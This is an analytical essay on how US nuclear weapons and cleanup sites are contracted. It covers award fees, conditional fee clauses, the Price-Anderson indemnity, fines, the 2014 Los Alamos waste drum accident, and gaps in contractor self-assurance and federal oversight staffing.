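In a hypothetical contract, the owner offers an award-fee pool of $60 million, with 50 per cent for delivery, 20 per cent for safe operations and 30 per cent for everything else. The operator is behind schedule and can either accept the delay or take a shortcut. The delay would lower its delivery score by 35 points and its fee by 0.35 × $30 million = $10.5 million. The shortcut would lower its safety score by 25 points and its fee by 0.25 × $12 million = $3 million.

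| | Delivery | Safe operations | Everything else | Total fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late but careful | 60% of $30m = $18.0m | 90% of $12m = $10.8m | 90% of $18m = $16.2m | $45.0m |
| On time, with the shortcut | 95% of $30m = $28.5m | 65% of $12m = $7.8m | 90% of $18m = $16.2m | $52.5m |

The shortcut earns the operator an extra $7.5 million, even though the owner notices it and marks the operator down. If the owner had only a one-in-three chance of noticing, the expected loss on safety would be $1 million rather than $3 million. The owner could make the two losses equal by raising the weight on safety to about 41 per cent of the pool and cutting delivery to 29 per cent, but few owners in a hurry would agree to that.

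Alternatively, the owner can make the whole fee conditional on safety. Suppose it treats the shortcut as a serious failure and takes back 26 per cent of everything the operator has earned. The fee falls from $52.5 million to about $38.9 million, which is $6.1 million less than the operator would have received for finishing late. Good marks for delivery no longer make up for the shortcut, because the penalty also reduces the fee earned for delivery.

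But a conditional fee deters the shortcut only if the penalty is likely enough. If the owner cuts the fee by 26 per cent only when an accident happens, the shortcut is profitable unless the chance of an accident exceeds 55 per cent. If the owner takes the whole fee, the threshold is about 14 per cent. For an accident with a one-in-a-hundred chance, the expected penalty is at most $525,000, so the shortcut is still profitable. Even if the operator would also lose five more contract years at $50 million each, the expected loss would be only about $3 million. A conditional fee is therefore much better at discouraging violations that inspectors can find beforehand than rare disasters.

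### The Energy Department's clause

DOE prescribed a conditional fee clause when it revised its fee policies in March 1999, according to its *Acquisition regulations*. The December 2024 version, *970.5215-3 Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2024), covers environment, safety and health as well as the protection of secrets. The contracting officer first works out what the operator has earned under the yearly plan and can then reduce that amount without the operator's agreement. The size of the cut depends on how serious the failure is.

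| Degree | Cut in the fee earned | Examples of safety failures |
|---|---|---|
| First | 26 to 100 per cent | A violation that causes, or could reasonably be expected to cause, serious injury or death; an accident that leads to a federal investigation board |
| Second | 11 to 26 per cent | A breach of the approved safety management system; an actual or near injury or exposure with minor long-term effects |
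| Third | Up to 11 per cent | Failure to correct known problems; repeated similar violations; failure to notify the department of an event |

The officer must also consider mitigating factors, such as how much control the operator had over the event, whether it found the problem itself and how good its general safety record is. The total cut cannot exceed the fee for the period. If the government learns of a failure later, it can still recover the money.

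The penalties for failing to report incidents are oddly uneven. An operator that does not promptly report a loss of Top Secret material commits a first-degree failure and risks its entire fee, while failing to report a safety event is a third-degree failure that can reduce the fee by at most 11 per cent. Hiding a serious accident may therefore add little to the penalty for the accident, though an operator that reports its own mistake may receive leniency.

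In several known cases, the money withheld after an accident was far less than 26 per cent. In 2013, sulphuric acid sprayed three workers at Livermore, severely burning two. The field office cut the operator's fee by $365,000, according to *Light penalties and lax oversight encourage weak safety culture* (2017), an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom. The operator still received $41.3 million for the year, so the cut was less than 1 per cent. After a detonator went off in a worker's hand at Sandia, NNSA withheld $686,000 for that accident and other problems, and the operator kept $26.3 million. The National Academy of Public Administration found that a safety incident at Idaho National Laboratory reduced the fiscal 2011 award from 94.3 to 92.6 per cent of the available fee.

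Under the current clause, the acid burns might well count as a first-degree failure, although mitigating factors could reduce the penalty. NNSA cut Los Alamos's fee by much more in 2014, which shows that it will sometimes take most of an operator's award fee. Even so, an operator deciding how much to spend on prevention has more reason to expect a small cut than a large one.

### Ninety per cent, most years

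The Center for Public Integrity found that operators earned on average 86 per cent of their maximum possible profit over a decade. That figure appears to include guaranteed profit as well as award fee, which would raise the percentage. In 2013 Livermore's operator won 78 per cent of its performance-related profit but 87 per cent of its total possible profit, because $19.8 million of the total was guaranteed.

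The more recent marks below come from Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*. They cover only the award fee and are, if anything, higher than the earlier marks.

| Site | Share of possible profit over the earlier decade | Fiscal 2025 rating | Share of award fee, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas City | 96% | Excellent | 92% |
| Sandia | 96% | Excellent | 92% |
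| Nevada | 91% | Excellent | 92% |
| Livermore | 85% | Excellent | 91% |
| Y-12 | 84% (with Pantex) | Excellent | 92% |
| Pantex | 84% (with Y-12) | Excellent | 92% |
| Savannah River | 80% | Very good | Not listed |
| Los Alamos | 78% | Very good | 89% |

The available figures for fiscal 2024 look similar. The operator of Y-12 and Pantex earned $110.2 million of its $119.6 million main award fee, or 92 per cent, according to NNSA.

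A high average could reflect good work rather than lenient marking. Kansas City, for example, met 99.8 per cent of its delivery requirements, according to NNSA's *KCNSC FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026). The fee may also be effective, because operators who perform well to avoid losing it will seldom have it cut. NNSA's response when an operator falls short is therefore more informative than the average.

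Los Alamos in fiscal 2025 is a good example. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) credits Triad, the laboratory's operator, with delivering its first war-reserve plutonium pit almost three months early. It also describes electric shocks, breached glovebox gloves and a "high number" of incidents across the site, and attributes these problems to poor application of safety programmes during work. Triad still received 85 per cent of the award fee for the goal that includes safety. All the shortcomings under that goal, including those in budgeting and information technology, cost it about $640,000. Across all six goals, it earned about $25.2 million of a possible $28.5 million.

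In 2012, Neile Miller, then the NNSA's deputy head, overrode Livermore's evaluation result. The laboratory's laser fusion effort had failed to deliver, it had mismanaged money on another project, and there had been several electrical safety incidents. It scored 78 per cent, two points short of what it needed for an automatic extra contract year. Miller added $541,527 to its fee, which was enough for it to qualify. She gave Los Alamos, which had also fallen short, a waiver and an extra year.

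Miller told Congress that she wanted to support the laboratories' new directors and called the decision a "one-time pass". Her motive was reasonable, since punishing a new director for a predecessor's failures may achieve little. But because the threshold was fixed, a half-million-dollar adjustment also earned an extra contract year, at a laboratory whose operator earned $41.3 million in the following year. When a small change in score has such a large effect, whoever sets the score is under great pressure. Livermore scored 78 per cent again in 2013, and this time NNSA refused the extra year.

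The problem predates NNSA. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1992), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, examined the first award fee for EG&G, then the operator of the Rocky Flats plutonium plant in Colorado. The Energy Department had found significant deficiencies and only marginal safety performance, but the company's overall rating was raised to "good", which earned it about $1.7 million.

Operators lose more when an objective milestone decides the payment. At Savannah River in fiscal 2025, the operator won only about $13 million of a possible $32 million in performance-based incentives, according to Exchange Monitor. The contractor cleaning up old waste at Los Alamos scored 82 per cent on the subjective part of its fee in both fiscal 2024 and 2025. Figures in another Exchange Monitor report imply that its score on the objective part rose from less than 79 per cent to 100 per cent. Objective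 measures are harder to manipulate, but most of them measure delivery, where strong incentives are most likely to draw effort away from safety.

### Rocky Flats and the closure contract

Rocky Flats later became the best-known case for large incentives. The plant had made plutonium pits for about 40 years. In 1995 officials estimated that cleaning it up would take 70 years and cost $35 billion, according to Government Executive's *Rocky Flats cleanup contract called model for future federal efforts* (2005). A company called Kaiser-Hill declared the physical work complete in October 2005.

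Kaiser-Hill's second contract at Rocky Flats, signed in 2000, paid costs plus an incentive fee. The sooner and more cheaply the company finished, the more it earned, up to $560 million. GAO's *Nuclear Cleanup of Rocky Flats* (2006) put its total fees since 1995 at about $630 million, or roughly 8 per cent of the cost of its contracts. The maximum for Triad is about 2.3 per cent. Kaiser-Hill shared its incentives with its workers, who could earn bonuses for ideas that saved money. One new method used a chemical to decontaminate gloveboxes so that crews could ship them whole instead of cutting them up.

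The 70-year estimate makes the result look more dramatic than it was. By 2001 the government was already aiming to close the site in 2006, although the project was behind schedule and over budget. The full cost, including pensions and long-term monitoring, was about $10 billion in 2005 dollars. The fee was one of several causes, and GAO also credited a faster regulatory process and favourable local conditions, such as a dry climate and thick rock that kept contamination out of deep drinking water.

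The department, the company and the regulators told GAO (2005) that the incentives had encouraged safe work, because one serious violation could shut down a building or the whole site, and every lost day put Kaiser-Hill's fee at risk. Hausman gave a similar explanation for the safety improvement at reactors with new owners. A federal health assessment later found no public health hazard for the surrounding communities. The statements to GAO and the health assessment are encouraging, but the statements are the opinion of people who ran or regulated the project, and the assessment concerns neighbours rather than workers.

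The work also suited an incentive fee unusually well, because everyone could see whether a building was gone. The operator had no reason to preserve the buildings for later use, so it could not earn money by wearing them out, which is the danger Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. Two outside regulators, the federal Environmental Protection Agency and the state of Colorado, had to approve the cleanup. A laboratory that must keep making pits in the same building for decades lacks these advantages, though its product is sometimes visible.

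Contamination left in the soil at Rocky Flats remained hard to see. GAO judged Kaiser-Hill's controls on its soil data to be robust, but found that the department had never independently tested whether they worked. The department also hadn't completed an independent check of the company's scans for remaining radiation. These checks mattered most because Kaiser-Hill earned more money by finishing quickly.

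### Too weak to matter, or strong enough to distort?

Most laboratory officials told the National Academy of Public Administration that the award fee was not their most important incentive. Staff cared more about contract extensions and their published scores, which local newspapers print. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a Sandia official wrote in a 2010 memo that putting the fee at risk did not make people there work harder. The memo deserves some scepticism, because Sandia's executives were working out how to negotiate a larger fixed fee.

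The fee is 2 or 3 per cent of a laboratory's budget, but that share understates its importance to the operator. Almost all of the budget passes through the operator to pay for salaries, equipment and buildings, and the fee is most of the money the parent companies stand to gain. In 2009 a senior NNSA official told Sandia's executives that operators made "virtually no financial investment" and faced very little financial risk. The fee also helps to pay the bonuses of senior managers, who have far more influence than a bench scientist over whether a production line restarts or waits for another review.

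So the fee can strongly motivate the few people who set the schedule even if it matters little to most of the staff. There is little evidence that it has changed their safety decisions. Glauthier and colleagues did find that the process of evaluating performance and awarding the fee had led laboratories to tick boxes and had damaged trust between them and the department.

A fixed fee looks better for a laboratory whether or not award fees motivate managers. If award fees have little effect, the yearly marking exercise takes more effort than it is worth, and if they do motivate managers, they steer them toward whatever is easiest to measure. The National Academy of Public Administration recommended a modest fixed fee, combined with award terms that could extend a five-year contract by up to ten years. Glauthier and colleagues also wanted fixed fees at the laboratories, though they accepted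 that incentive fees might suit some kinds of production.

NNSA has not followed this advice. Livermore's available award fee was $29.8 million in fiscal 2011 and is about twice that in the fiscal 2026 plan, not adjusted for inflation or the laboratory's growth. The agency may be open to change. Its second-highest official, Scott Pappano, has said he is "absolutely considering contracting differently" (Defense Daily, *NNSA Should Approach Contracting Differently, Pappano Says*).

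An owner that adopts a fixed fee can still penalise unsafe work, because the Energy Department's conditional clause applies to fixed fees too. In the invented example, an operator with a fixed fee of $52.5 million would gain nothing by taking the shortcut and could still lose at least $13.65 million for a first-degree failure. It would have little financial reason to finish on time, so the owner would have to rely on professional pride, close supervision and the prospect of more contract years. An owner in a hurry may find that hard to accept, but paying for speed restores the $7.5 million incentive to take the shortcut.

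## Deciding who pays for accidents and violations

An operator that runs a site badly stands to lose little more than its fee, while a serious nuclear accident could do billions of dollars of damage. A government has to decide who will pay the difference. In the United States, the government pays it, and fines operators for breaking safety rules instead of making them pay for accidents.

### Why operators ask for an indemnity

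Without indemnity, a company running a plutonium building would risk everything it owns for that fee. Brown (2021), commenting for a group of Energy Department contractors, argued that a large accident could bankrupt an operator and leave the victims without compensation. According to the Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023), most of the organisations that answered a public request for comments in 2021 wanted the indemnity to continue and said they might not keep working for the department without it.

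These organisations had an obvious interest in the answer, but evidence from the insurance market supports their position. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers the country's commercial reactors, has routinely refused to insure the department's contractors because of the sites' old contamination and history of lawsuits. In 1998 it estimated that any cover would be limited to $200 million, with a premium of $500,000 to $2 million a year for each contractor. Premiums for 60 main contractors would have totalled $30 million to $120 million a year, for cover equal to about 2 per cent of the indemnity at the time. The department would also have had to reimburse the premiums.

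### What the indemnity covers

The indemnity comes from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* obliges the Department of Energy, until the end of 2065, to indemnify any contractor whose work could cause a nuclear accident. The indemnity was optional until 1988, when Congress made it mandatory and raised the amount from $500 million to $9.43 billion. The limit is now $16.6 billion for an accident in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), and $2 billion for one abroad. The limit includes any of the contractor's legal costs that the Secretary of Energy approves.

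The same figure caps what the courts can award. If the damage is likely to exceed it, the president must send Congress a compensation plan, and Congress decides what to do. The operator therefore pays no compensation, even if the damage exceeds the limit.

The indemnity protects anyone who might be liable, including subcontractors, suppliers and people with no connection to the work. The example used when Congress debated the original bill was an airline whose badly maintained plane crashes into a reactor. In February 2025 a federal appeals court also interpreted the indemnity broadly, in a case about a company that had no contract with the government, according to the National Law Review's *Expanded Interpretation of Price-Anderson Act Is Another Positive Sign*. The indemnity covers sabotage and terrorism, and excludes only acts of war, workers' compensation claims and some property at the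 accident site.

According to the Department of Energy, the indemnity applies even if the operator caused the accident through gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The department describes another federal indemnity, for hazardous defence work, as excluding both, so Congress could have done the same here. The broad indemnity helps victims because they have a single payer and do not need to work out which of several companies was at fault. But a state could protect the public without also protecting a reckless operator, by paying the victims first and then reclaiming the money from the operator.

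Owners of commercial reactors have more at stake. Each plant must carry $500 million of insurance. If the damage from an accident exceeds that, the owners of all 95 large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. Every owner therefore has a financial reason to care whether the others are safe. The operators of government-owned sites have no such arrangement.

The state's promise has cost little so far. The largest recent case was a $375 million settlement with landowners near Rocky Flats. In 2019 a subcontractor working for Los Alamos broke open a sealed radioactive source at the University of Washington. The breach released very little material, but more than 200 people had to move out, and the total cost was about $150 million. The department concludes that insuring itself has cost less than premiums would have. That may well be true, but a few decades without a catastrophe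 are weak evidence of the expected cost of one.

### Too little care, with or without an indemnity

Critics say this arrangement creates a moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else bears the loss. The department replies that the indemnity makes its sites safer, because it attracts better contractors and makes them subject to safety fines. Both claims could be true, since the indemnity may attract better companies and still leave each one less careful than it would be with its own money at risk.

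But removing the indemnity would not solve the problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed people and companies that could cause more harm than they could pay for. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, because that is the most a court can take. Similarly, a utility with $100 million might build a reactor that could do billions of dollars of damage and spend too little on making it safe.

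In Shavell's model, *x* is the amount spent on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident and ℓ is the damage it would do. The best level of care minimises x + p(x)ℓ, which means spending on care until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected damage. A company whose assets *y* are less than ℓ can lose only *y*. If it is indifferent to risk, it minimises x + p(x)y and therefore spends too little on care.

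Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of damage, and its yearly chance is 0.01/(1 + *x*), where *x* is spending on extra care in millions of dollars a year. With no extra care, the chance is 1 per cent.

| | Most the decision-maker can lose | Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | $10 billion | $9 million | 0.1% | $10 million |
| Company without an indemnity | $400 million | $1 million | 0.5% | $50 million |
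| Company with a full indemnity | Nothing | Nothing | 1% | $100 million |

Removing the indemnity halves the danger in this example but leaves it five times too high. A company with assets of $100 million or less would spend nothing on extra care even if it were fully liable. This matters at sites where the operator is a company created for the contract, with few assets of its own. Triad's three members guarantee its performance, which puts more wealth behind it, but a $16.6 billion claim would still ruin most companies and universities.

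The liability rule also affects how much a company spends on safety. Shavell shows that companies with limited assets have a stronger incentive to take care if they are liable only when careless, because proper care then frees them from liability. With the numbers above, a company worth $2.5 billion would have reason to spend the full $9 million under that rule, but only $4 million if it were liable regardless of fault. After a severe release, Price-Anderson makes operators give up the defence that they were not at fault. This makes claims easier for victims and barely weakens deterrence, because the state is paying anyway.

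*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* describes an exception to the theory. Under certain conditions, companies that can't pay for the harm they cause can spend too much on preventing an accident. In the paper's analysis, this never happens when the precaution only makes the accident less severe.

Insurance can restore the incentive to be careful if the insurer can see how careful the customer is and sets the premium accordingly. If the insurer cannot see this, insurance makes the customer less careful. Shavell's example is a utility whose insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its reactor staff. Under Price-Anderson, the state is in effect the insurer. It has a field office on site, so it can see more than most insurers, but it does not charge the operator a premium that rises with the risk.

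The law allows a middle course, in which the Secretary of Energy requires a contractor to provide some financial protection of its own and the indemnity starts above that amount. If the operator in the example had to bear the first $400 million, it would behave like the company in the second row. It would spend $1 million on care and expect to pay $2 million a year in damages, so it might ask for $3 million more in fee. The expected damage would fall by $50 million. Real companies dislike risk and would ask for more, and some universities would probably refuse. The contract would also have to stop the operator from charging its share back to the government as a cost.

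### Fines in place of liability

In 1988 Congress made the indemnity mandatory and gave the department power to fine the indemnified contractors. These civil penalties do roughly what a higher insurance premium would do. They also avoid part of Shavell's problem, because the department can fine an operator for a violation before it causes any damage, while the operator can still afford to pay.

The Department of Energy's *Civil Penalty Tables* (2025) give the maximum for each violation. For a continuing violation, each day can count separately.

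| Type of violation | Original maximum | Maximum from December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety | $100,000 (1988) | $262,614 |
| Protection of classified information | $100,000 (1999) | $187,668 |
| Worker safety | $70,000 (2002) | $121,876 |

These amounts apply to the most serious violations, those that cause harm or could easily have done so. For nuclear safety, the maximum is half as much at the middle level and a tenth as much at the lowest.

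Many of the best-known operators were originally exempt from fines. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities* (1993) list seven, including the University of California at Los Alamos and Livermore, Battelle at Pacific Northwest, and one commercial company, AT&T, at Sandia. The Department of Energy also automatically cancelled any fine on other non-profit educational institutions. It could still issue a public notice of violation, but without a fine.

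Congress ended both privileges for contracts signed on or after 8 August 2005. Non-profits now pay fines, but their total fines in a year cannot exceed the fee they received that year. This cap will rarely limit what they pay. If Triad counts as a non-profit, as its membership suggests, it would take about 180 maximum fines to equal the fee it earned in its sixth year.

A fine would have no effect if the operator could add it to its reimbursable costs. Federal purchasing rules generally prevent this, unless the operator broke the law by following its contract or a contracting officer's written instructions. The operator must usually also pay its own legal costs if the government brings a case that ends in a penalty. If the operator wins, it can recover up to 80 per cent of those costs. In lawsuits over a nuclear accident, however, the indemnity covers the damages and approved legal costs.

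Individuals have less protection than their employers. A contractor's employees and directors can face criminal penalties for knowingly and wilfully breaking nuclear safety rules, but not for ordinary carelessness. The threat of prosecution may worry a senior manager more than a corporate fine.

### Nineteen of twenty-one

The Center for Public Integrity found that, in the decade to 2017, the department waived or significantly reduced 19 of the 21 major fines that its enforcement staff had said the law allowed. This cut the total from a possible $7.3 million to $4 million, about 0.2 per cent of the more than $2 billion in profit that the operators made over the decade.

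One of the waived fines concerned an experiment at Sandia in August 2011. Someone turned the wrong valve, and molten lithium sprayed onto a coolant pipe. The resulting explosion lifted the roof and knocked one worker down, and debris narrowly missed another. The project was due to finish in three days, and government investigators found it "sufficiently behind schedule so as to encourage short cuts". In 2014 the department proposed a fine of $412,500 but waived all of it because Sandia had improved its safety culture since the explosion, although it had also had two further serious accidents by then.

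There is a reasonable argument for leniency. Under the regulations, enforcement staff should give credit to operators that find, report and correct their own violations. The owner relies on the contractor assurance system for much of its information, and an operator that expects a fine for every problem it reports will report fewer. The argument is much stronger for a fault only the operator could have found than for an explosion that lifted a roof.

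The totals are also small because the worker safety rules let the department fine an operator or reduce its fee for a violation, but not both. The former head of the federal workplace safety agency told the Center for Public Integrity that he had never seen anything like this restriction. The nuclear safety rules treat fines and fee decisions separately.

The department describes its enforcement office as a counterweight to schedule and budget pressure. At the weapons sites, however, the head of NNSA signs the notices after considering the office's recommendation. NNSA, which is also the customer waiting for the warheads, therefore makes the final decision on whether to fine the company making them.

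Enforcement is also slow. The Department of Energy had at least five cases open or newly decided between July 2025 and August 2026. One began in March 2023, when a worker at a uranium conversion plant near Paducah, Kentucky, was overexposed to the solvent toluene. The department announced preliminary notices more than two years later (*DOE Cites Mid America Conversion Services LLC and Omni Services*, 2025) and issued a final notice in August 2026 (*Final Notice of Violation, Omni Services, LLC*, 2026). After a worker at Savannah River lost a thumb in August 2025, the National Nuclear Security Administration took a year to issue a preliminary notice (*Preliminary Notice of Violation*, 2026). A penalty imposed three years after an accident may fall on managers who had nothing to do with it.

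### The drum from Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Security, a consortium of Bechtel, the University of California and two other companies, ran the laboratory before Triad. The most expensive recent failure at the weapons sites involved plutonium waste that it was sending to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a government repository in salt beds 2,150 feet below the New Mexico desert. Staff had made unauthorised changes to how they handled the waste, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Nuclear Contractor's Award Fee Slashed by 90 Percent*. Investigators traced the accident to a drum in which packers had used organic, wheat-based cat litter as an absorbent. The litter reacted with nitrate salts in the waste.

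On 14 February 2014 the drum burst underground. Radioactive material got into the air and contaminated a ventilation shaft leading to the surface, and 21 workers received low doses of radiation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident*. One nuclear waste specialist told the newspaper that the release was trivial and the punishment excessive. The health effects do seem to have been small. Most of the cost came from the years-long closure of the country's only deep repository for this kind of waste.

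The department judged the accident a first-degree failure, the worst category in its conditional fee clause. The consortium received $6.25 million of the $63.4 million it could have earned for 2014, a loss of about $57 million. The drum accounted for only part of the loss, because the laboratory had also been unable to carry out major plutonium work that year. NNSA also took back an extra contract year, and the consortium later lost the contract.

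New Mexico separately fined the laboratory $36.6 million for breaking about two dozen state rules. The department and the consortium argued that the state had no legal power to impose the fine. The parties settled in 2016, when the department agreed to fund about $74 million of roads and other projects in the state. Federal taxpayers therefore paid to settle a penalty imposed partly on the operator.

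Taxpayers also paid for the recovery. The Los Angeles Times expected the accident to cost almost $1 billion, and by 2017 the Center for Public Integrity put the government's bill at $1.5 billion. The indemnity mattered little here because it covers claims by outsiders, and the loss was mostly the government's own. An owner that reimburses its contractor's costs bears such losses even without an indemnity.

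### What a safer drum was worth

The consortium's lost fee was 3.8 per cent of the $1.5 billion cost of the drum accident. A better check on the waste that lowered the chance of the accident by one percentage point would have been worth $15 million to the public, but only $570,000 to the operator. Reif reports in *Safety at Nuclear Sites Scrutinized* that NNSA later pointed out it had withheld more than $82 million over safety and operational problems at Los Alamos between 2013 and 2016. That is still only 5.5 per cent of the accident's cost.

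The comparison overstates the operator's incentive to skip the check, because the owner reimburses its cost. If the check causes no delay, even $570,000 is a good reason to carry it out. Under the regulations, a lack of money does not excuse a violation. An operator that cannot afford to comply must request a written exemption or work with the department to change, reduce or stop the activity.

The operator loses money mainly through delay. In the invented contract described earlier, finishing late cost the operator $10.5 million in fee. If the better check caused the same delay, the operator would lose $9.9 million by adopting it, while the public would gain $15 million minus whatever the delay cost it. Reimbursement is also limited because a site's budget is fixed for the year, so money spent on safety cannot go towards the deliveries that earn the fee.

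An operator may also worry about its reputation and its next contract. The department's former inspector general told the Center for Public Integrity that nothing gets a contractor's attention like putting its contract out to competition. Los Alamos earned its operators about $56 million a year in profit over the decade to 2017. If the accident also cost an operator five years of profit at that rate, its total loss would rise to about $340 million, and the one-point reduction in risk would be worth $3.4 million to it. That is six times as much as before, but less than a quarter of what the public would gain.

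Damage to a parent company's reputation could add to this, though nobody has reliably estimated how much. To close the gap completely, the operator would have to expect to lose $1.5 billion, about 27 years of profit at Los Alamos. No university or engineering company is likely to accept those terms. An owner that wants the better check will have to require it in advance and schedule time for it.

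## Writing safety rules into the contract and checking that they are kept

An owner requires a safeguard in advance by writing it into the contract. The owner then has to check whether the operator is keeping the safeguard in place, usually with far fewer staff than the operator has.

### From a departmental order to a day's work

The Energy Department sets many of its safety requirements in internal directives called *orders*. NNSA makes its operators follow them mainly by including them in contracts, according to GAO's *Nuclear and Worker Safety* (2007). The contract for Fermilab, a physics laboratory in Illinois, lists when the department added, updated or removed each order. Other safety rules are federal regulations, which apply to the operator directly, and breaking them can lead to fines.

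An order can't cover every hazard in a particular building, so the operator has to analyse them itself. For a nuclear facility, it works out what could go wrong and proposes safeguards, such as ventilation systems or a limit on how much plutonium workers may keep in one place. The owner's officials review and approve the analysis before work begins. Since 1996 the department has also expected workers to identify and reduce the hazards of each job, under a programme called integrated safety management.

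The owner has the final say over the safeguards, but the operator writes the analysis. An official can reject a safeguard that looks too weak, but a hazard that the operator left out is much harder to notice, especially for someone who doesn't work in the building.

Once work begins, the operator checks itself through its contractor assurance system. GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) lists the six elements that the department's oversight order, 226.1B, requires of this system.

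| Element | What the operator must have |
|---|---|
| Validation | A method for testing whether the assurance system itself works |
| Self-assessment | Rigorous inspections of its own work that cover the activities with the worst possible consequences |
| Issues management | A record of problems, graded by risk and priority |
| Communication | Prompt reports to the contracting officer |
| Feedback | A way to use past lessons when planning work and looking for hazards |
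| Measures | Targets, and comparisons with other contractors, industry and research institutions |

The operator decides how to provide these elements. It sends the owner a description of its system for approval, usually within 60 to 180 days of winning the contract.

The field office then checks the operator. Its staff watch work, attend safety meetings, carry out their own inspections and assess the operator's assurance system. At nuclear facilities they must do a minimum amount of this, however good the operator seems. Beyond the minimum, they should check more where the assurance system is weak and can check less where it is strong. This can save a lot of effort, provided the owner knows which systems are strong. Headquarters checks the field offices.

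### "Effective", without a definition

GAO's audit, published in August 2026, suggests that the owner often does not know. The auditors examined three large nuclear waste cleanup contracts. They read assessments, contracts and fee documents, interviewed officials and contractors, and visited the Idaho site.

| Site | Contractor | Contract value | Field office's verdict on the assurance system |
|---|---|---|---|
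| Hanford | Central Plateau Cleanup Company | $10 billion | Effective |
| Idaho | Idaho Environmental Coalition | $6.4 billion | Effective |
| Los Alamos | N3B | $2.1 billion | None given |

N3B cleans up old waste at Los Alamos and is separate from Triad, which runs the weapons laboratory. GAO chose the three contracts deliberately, so the results may not hold for other sites.

None of the field offices had defined "effective" or set criteria for it, and GAO could not work out how two of them had decided that their contractors' systems were effective. Hanford's field office approved its contractor's system in the same document that described poor planning and operations. These problems were serious enough that the department had demanded a formal plan to correct them.

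The Hanford contractor's own records were worse. In January 2024 it reviewed 33 problems from the previous two years, all in the two most serious categories, and found that it had improperly closed and poorly documented 13 of them, or nearly 40 per cent. The sample is small, so if the contractor chose it at random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25 to 56 per cent. Even the lower figure would be bad. Closing a problem only on paper is worse than leaving it open, because people stop looking at it.

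The contractor deserves some credit for finding these errors itself. But a wider review by the department's Office of Enterprise Assessments, which manages none of the sites, suggests that Hanford was not unusual. In 2024 the office examined a representative sample of about 4,000 problems at nine sites and found that contractors had managed 25 per cent of them inadequately. Four contractors had labelled hundreds of breaches of nuclear safety requirements as suggestions or optional improvements, so they acted on them late or not at all. GAO reports that many of the weaknesses made work less safe and raised the chance of more serious harm, including deaths.

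An owner could detect failures on this scale without checking every file. If 39 per cent of closures are faulty, an official who picks five at random has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 10 per cent are faulty, the official must check 22 to have a 90 per cent chance. The official must also be able to recognise a faulty closure, which may take years of experience with the equipment.

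GAO found no evidence that any of the three contractors lost part of its fee or received a lower rating because of poor self-checking between 2022 and 2024. At Idaho, the fees based partly on self-checking were worth between $1 million and $5.2 million a year, on a contract averaging $430 million a year. One contracting officer told GAO that self-checking was left out of the incentives because there were other priorities.

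The department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, which include defining "effective" and setting consequences for failure. It had already agreed to develop criteria after the independent safety board pointed out in 2022 that they were missing, but in January 2026 headquarters officials knew of no concrete work on them.

Officials have reason to hesitate. They told GAO that a target for the number of self-inspections could encourage quantity over quality, and that contractors already have an interest in showing favourable figures. Holmstrom and Milgrom identified this problem with rewarding whatever is easiest to measure. A fee that rose as reported problems fell would be especially harmful, because the contractor could earn it by reporting fewer of them. Rewarding accuracy would be safer. Officials could recheck a sample of the problems the contractor has recorded as resolved, and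 base part of the fee on how many actually were.

### Fewer people to do the checking

The owner has fewer staff to do more work. NNSA had 1,991 federal employees in late 2024 but only 1,755 by early 2026, a fall of almost 12 per cent, according to Defense Daily. The agency hired very few people for about a year, while many employees retired or resigned. The losses include nuclear engineers and contract specialists. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* puts the contractor workforce at about 70,000, or roughly 40 people for each federal employee. GAO also found that the agency had cut back its oversight of nuclear material security (Newhouse, 2026, *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*).

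The agency's budget request for 2027 would restore the earlier staff numbers but not the experience of the people who left.

The cleanup office has lost far more staff. Its workforce fell from 1,272 to 856 between fiscal 2023 and 2025, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026), and 45 per cent of its posts were vacant. It had 19 nuclear engineers and 23 vacancies for more. Most of those who left in 2025 took the government's deferred resignation offer, which let them stop work early and still be paid. The office was already short of people, and GAO's 2024 report put its vacancy rate at 17 per cent.

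Vacancy rates at the three field offices in the August audit ranged from 38 per cent at Idaho to 62 per cent at Los Alamos. Cary's *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff* reports that Hanford's staff fell by 96, from 305 to 209. That is a drop of 31 per cent, so the 37 per cent in the headline looks too high. Qualifying to direct some of Hanford's projects can take up to ten years.

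Several cleanup sites also lack facility representatives, the officials who watch a contractor's daily operations, according to the American Nuclear Society's *GAO: Staffing problems continue to plague DOE-EM* (2026). These officials need a year or more of training.

Officials told GAO that the vacancies had not yet stopped any work. The department has kept work going partly by hiring support contractors and moving some tasks to the companies that run the sites. Because they are short of staff, cleanup officials also expect to rely more on contractors' assurance systems and less on their own checks. Under the department's own order, however, a contractor should earn that reliance by showing that its system works.

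### Letting operators approve their own projects

The department is also giving operators some decisions that its own officials used to make. A large construction project needs a series of approvals, from the choice of design to the start of operations. In March 2025 the Secretary of Energy directed the department to let officials delegate these approvals for projects costing up to $300 million, up from $50 million. The Office of Science, which oversees ten of the national laboratories, has since given this authority to laboratory directors for 20 projects at nine laboratories, according to GAO's *DOE Project Streamlining* (July 2026). Laboratory directors work for the operators, so the operators now decide whether these projects of their own are ready to go ahead.

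The Office of Science argues that this removes duplication, because the directors already reviewed the same documents before sending them to Washington. It can take the authority back if a project runs into trouble. It also kept control of eight projects that met the cost limit, citing reasons that included nuclear hazards, technical complexity and staff shortages at the laboratory.

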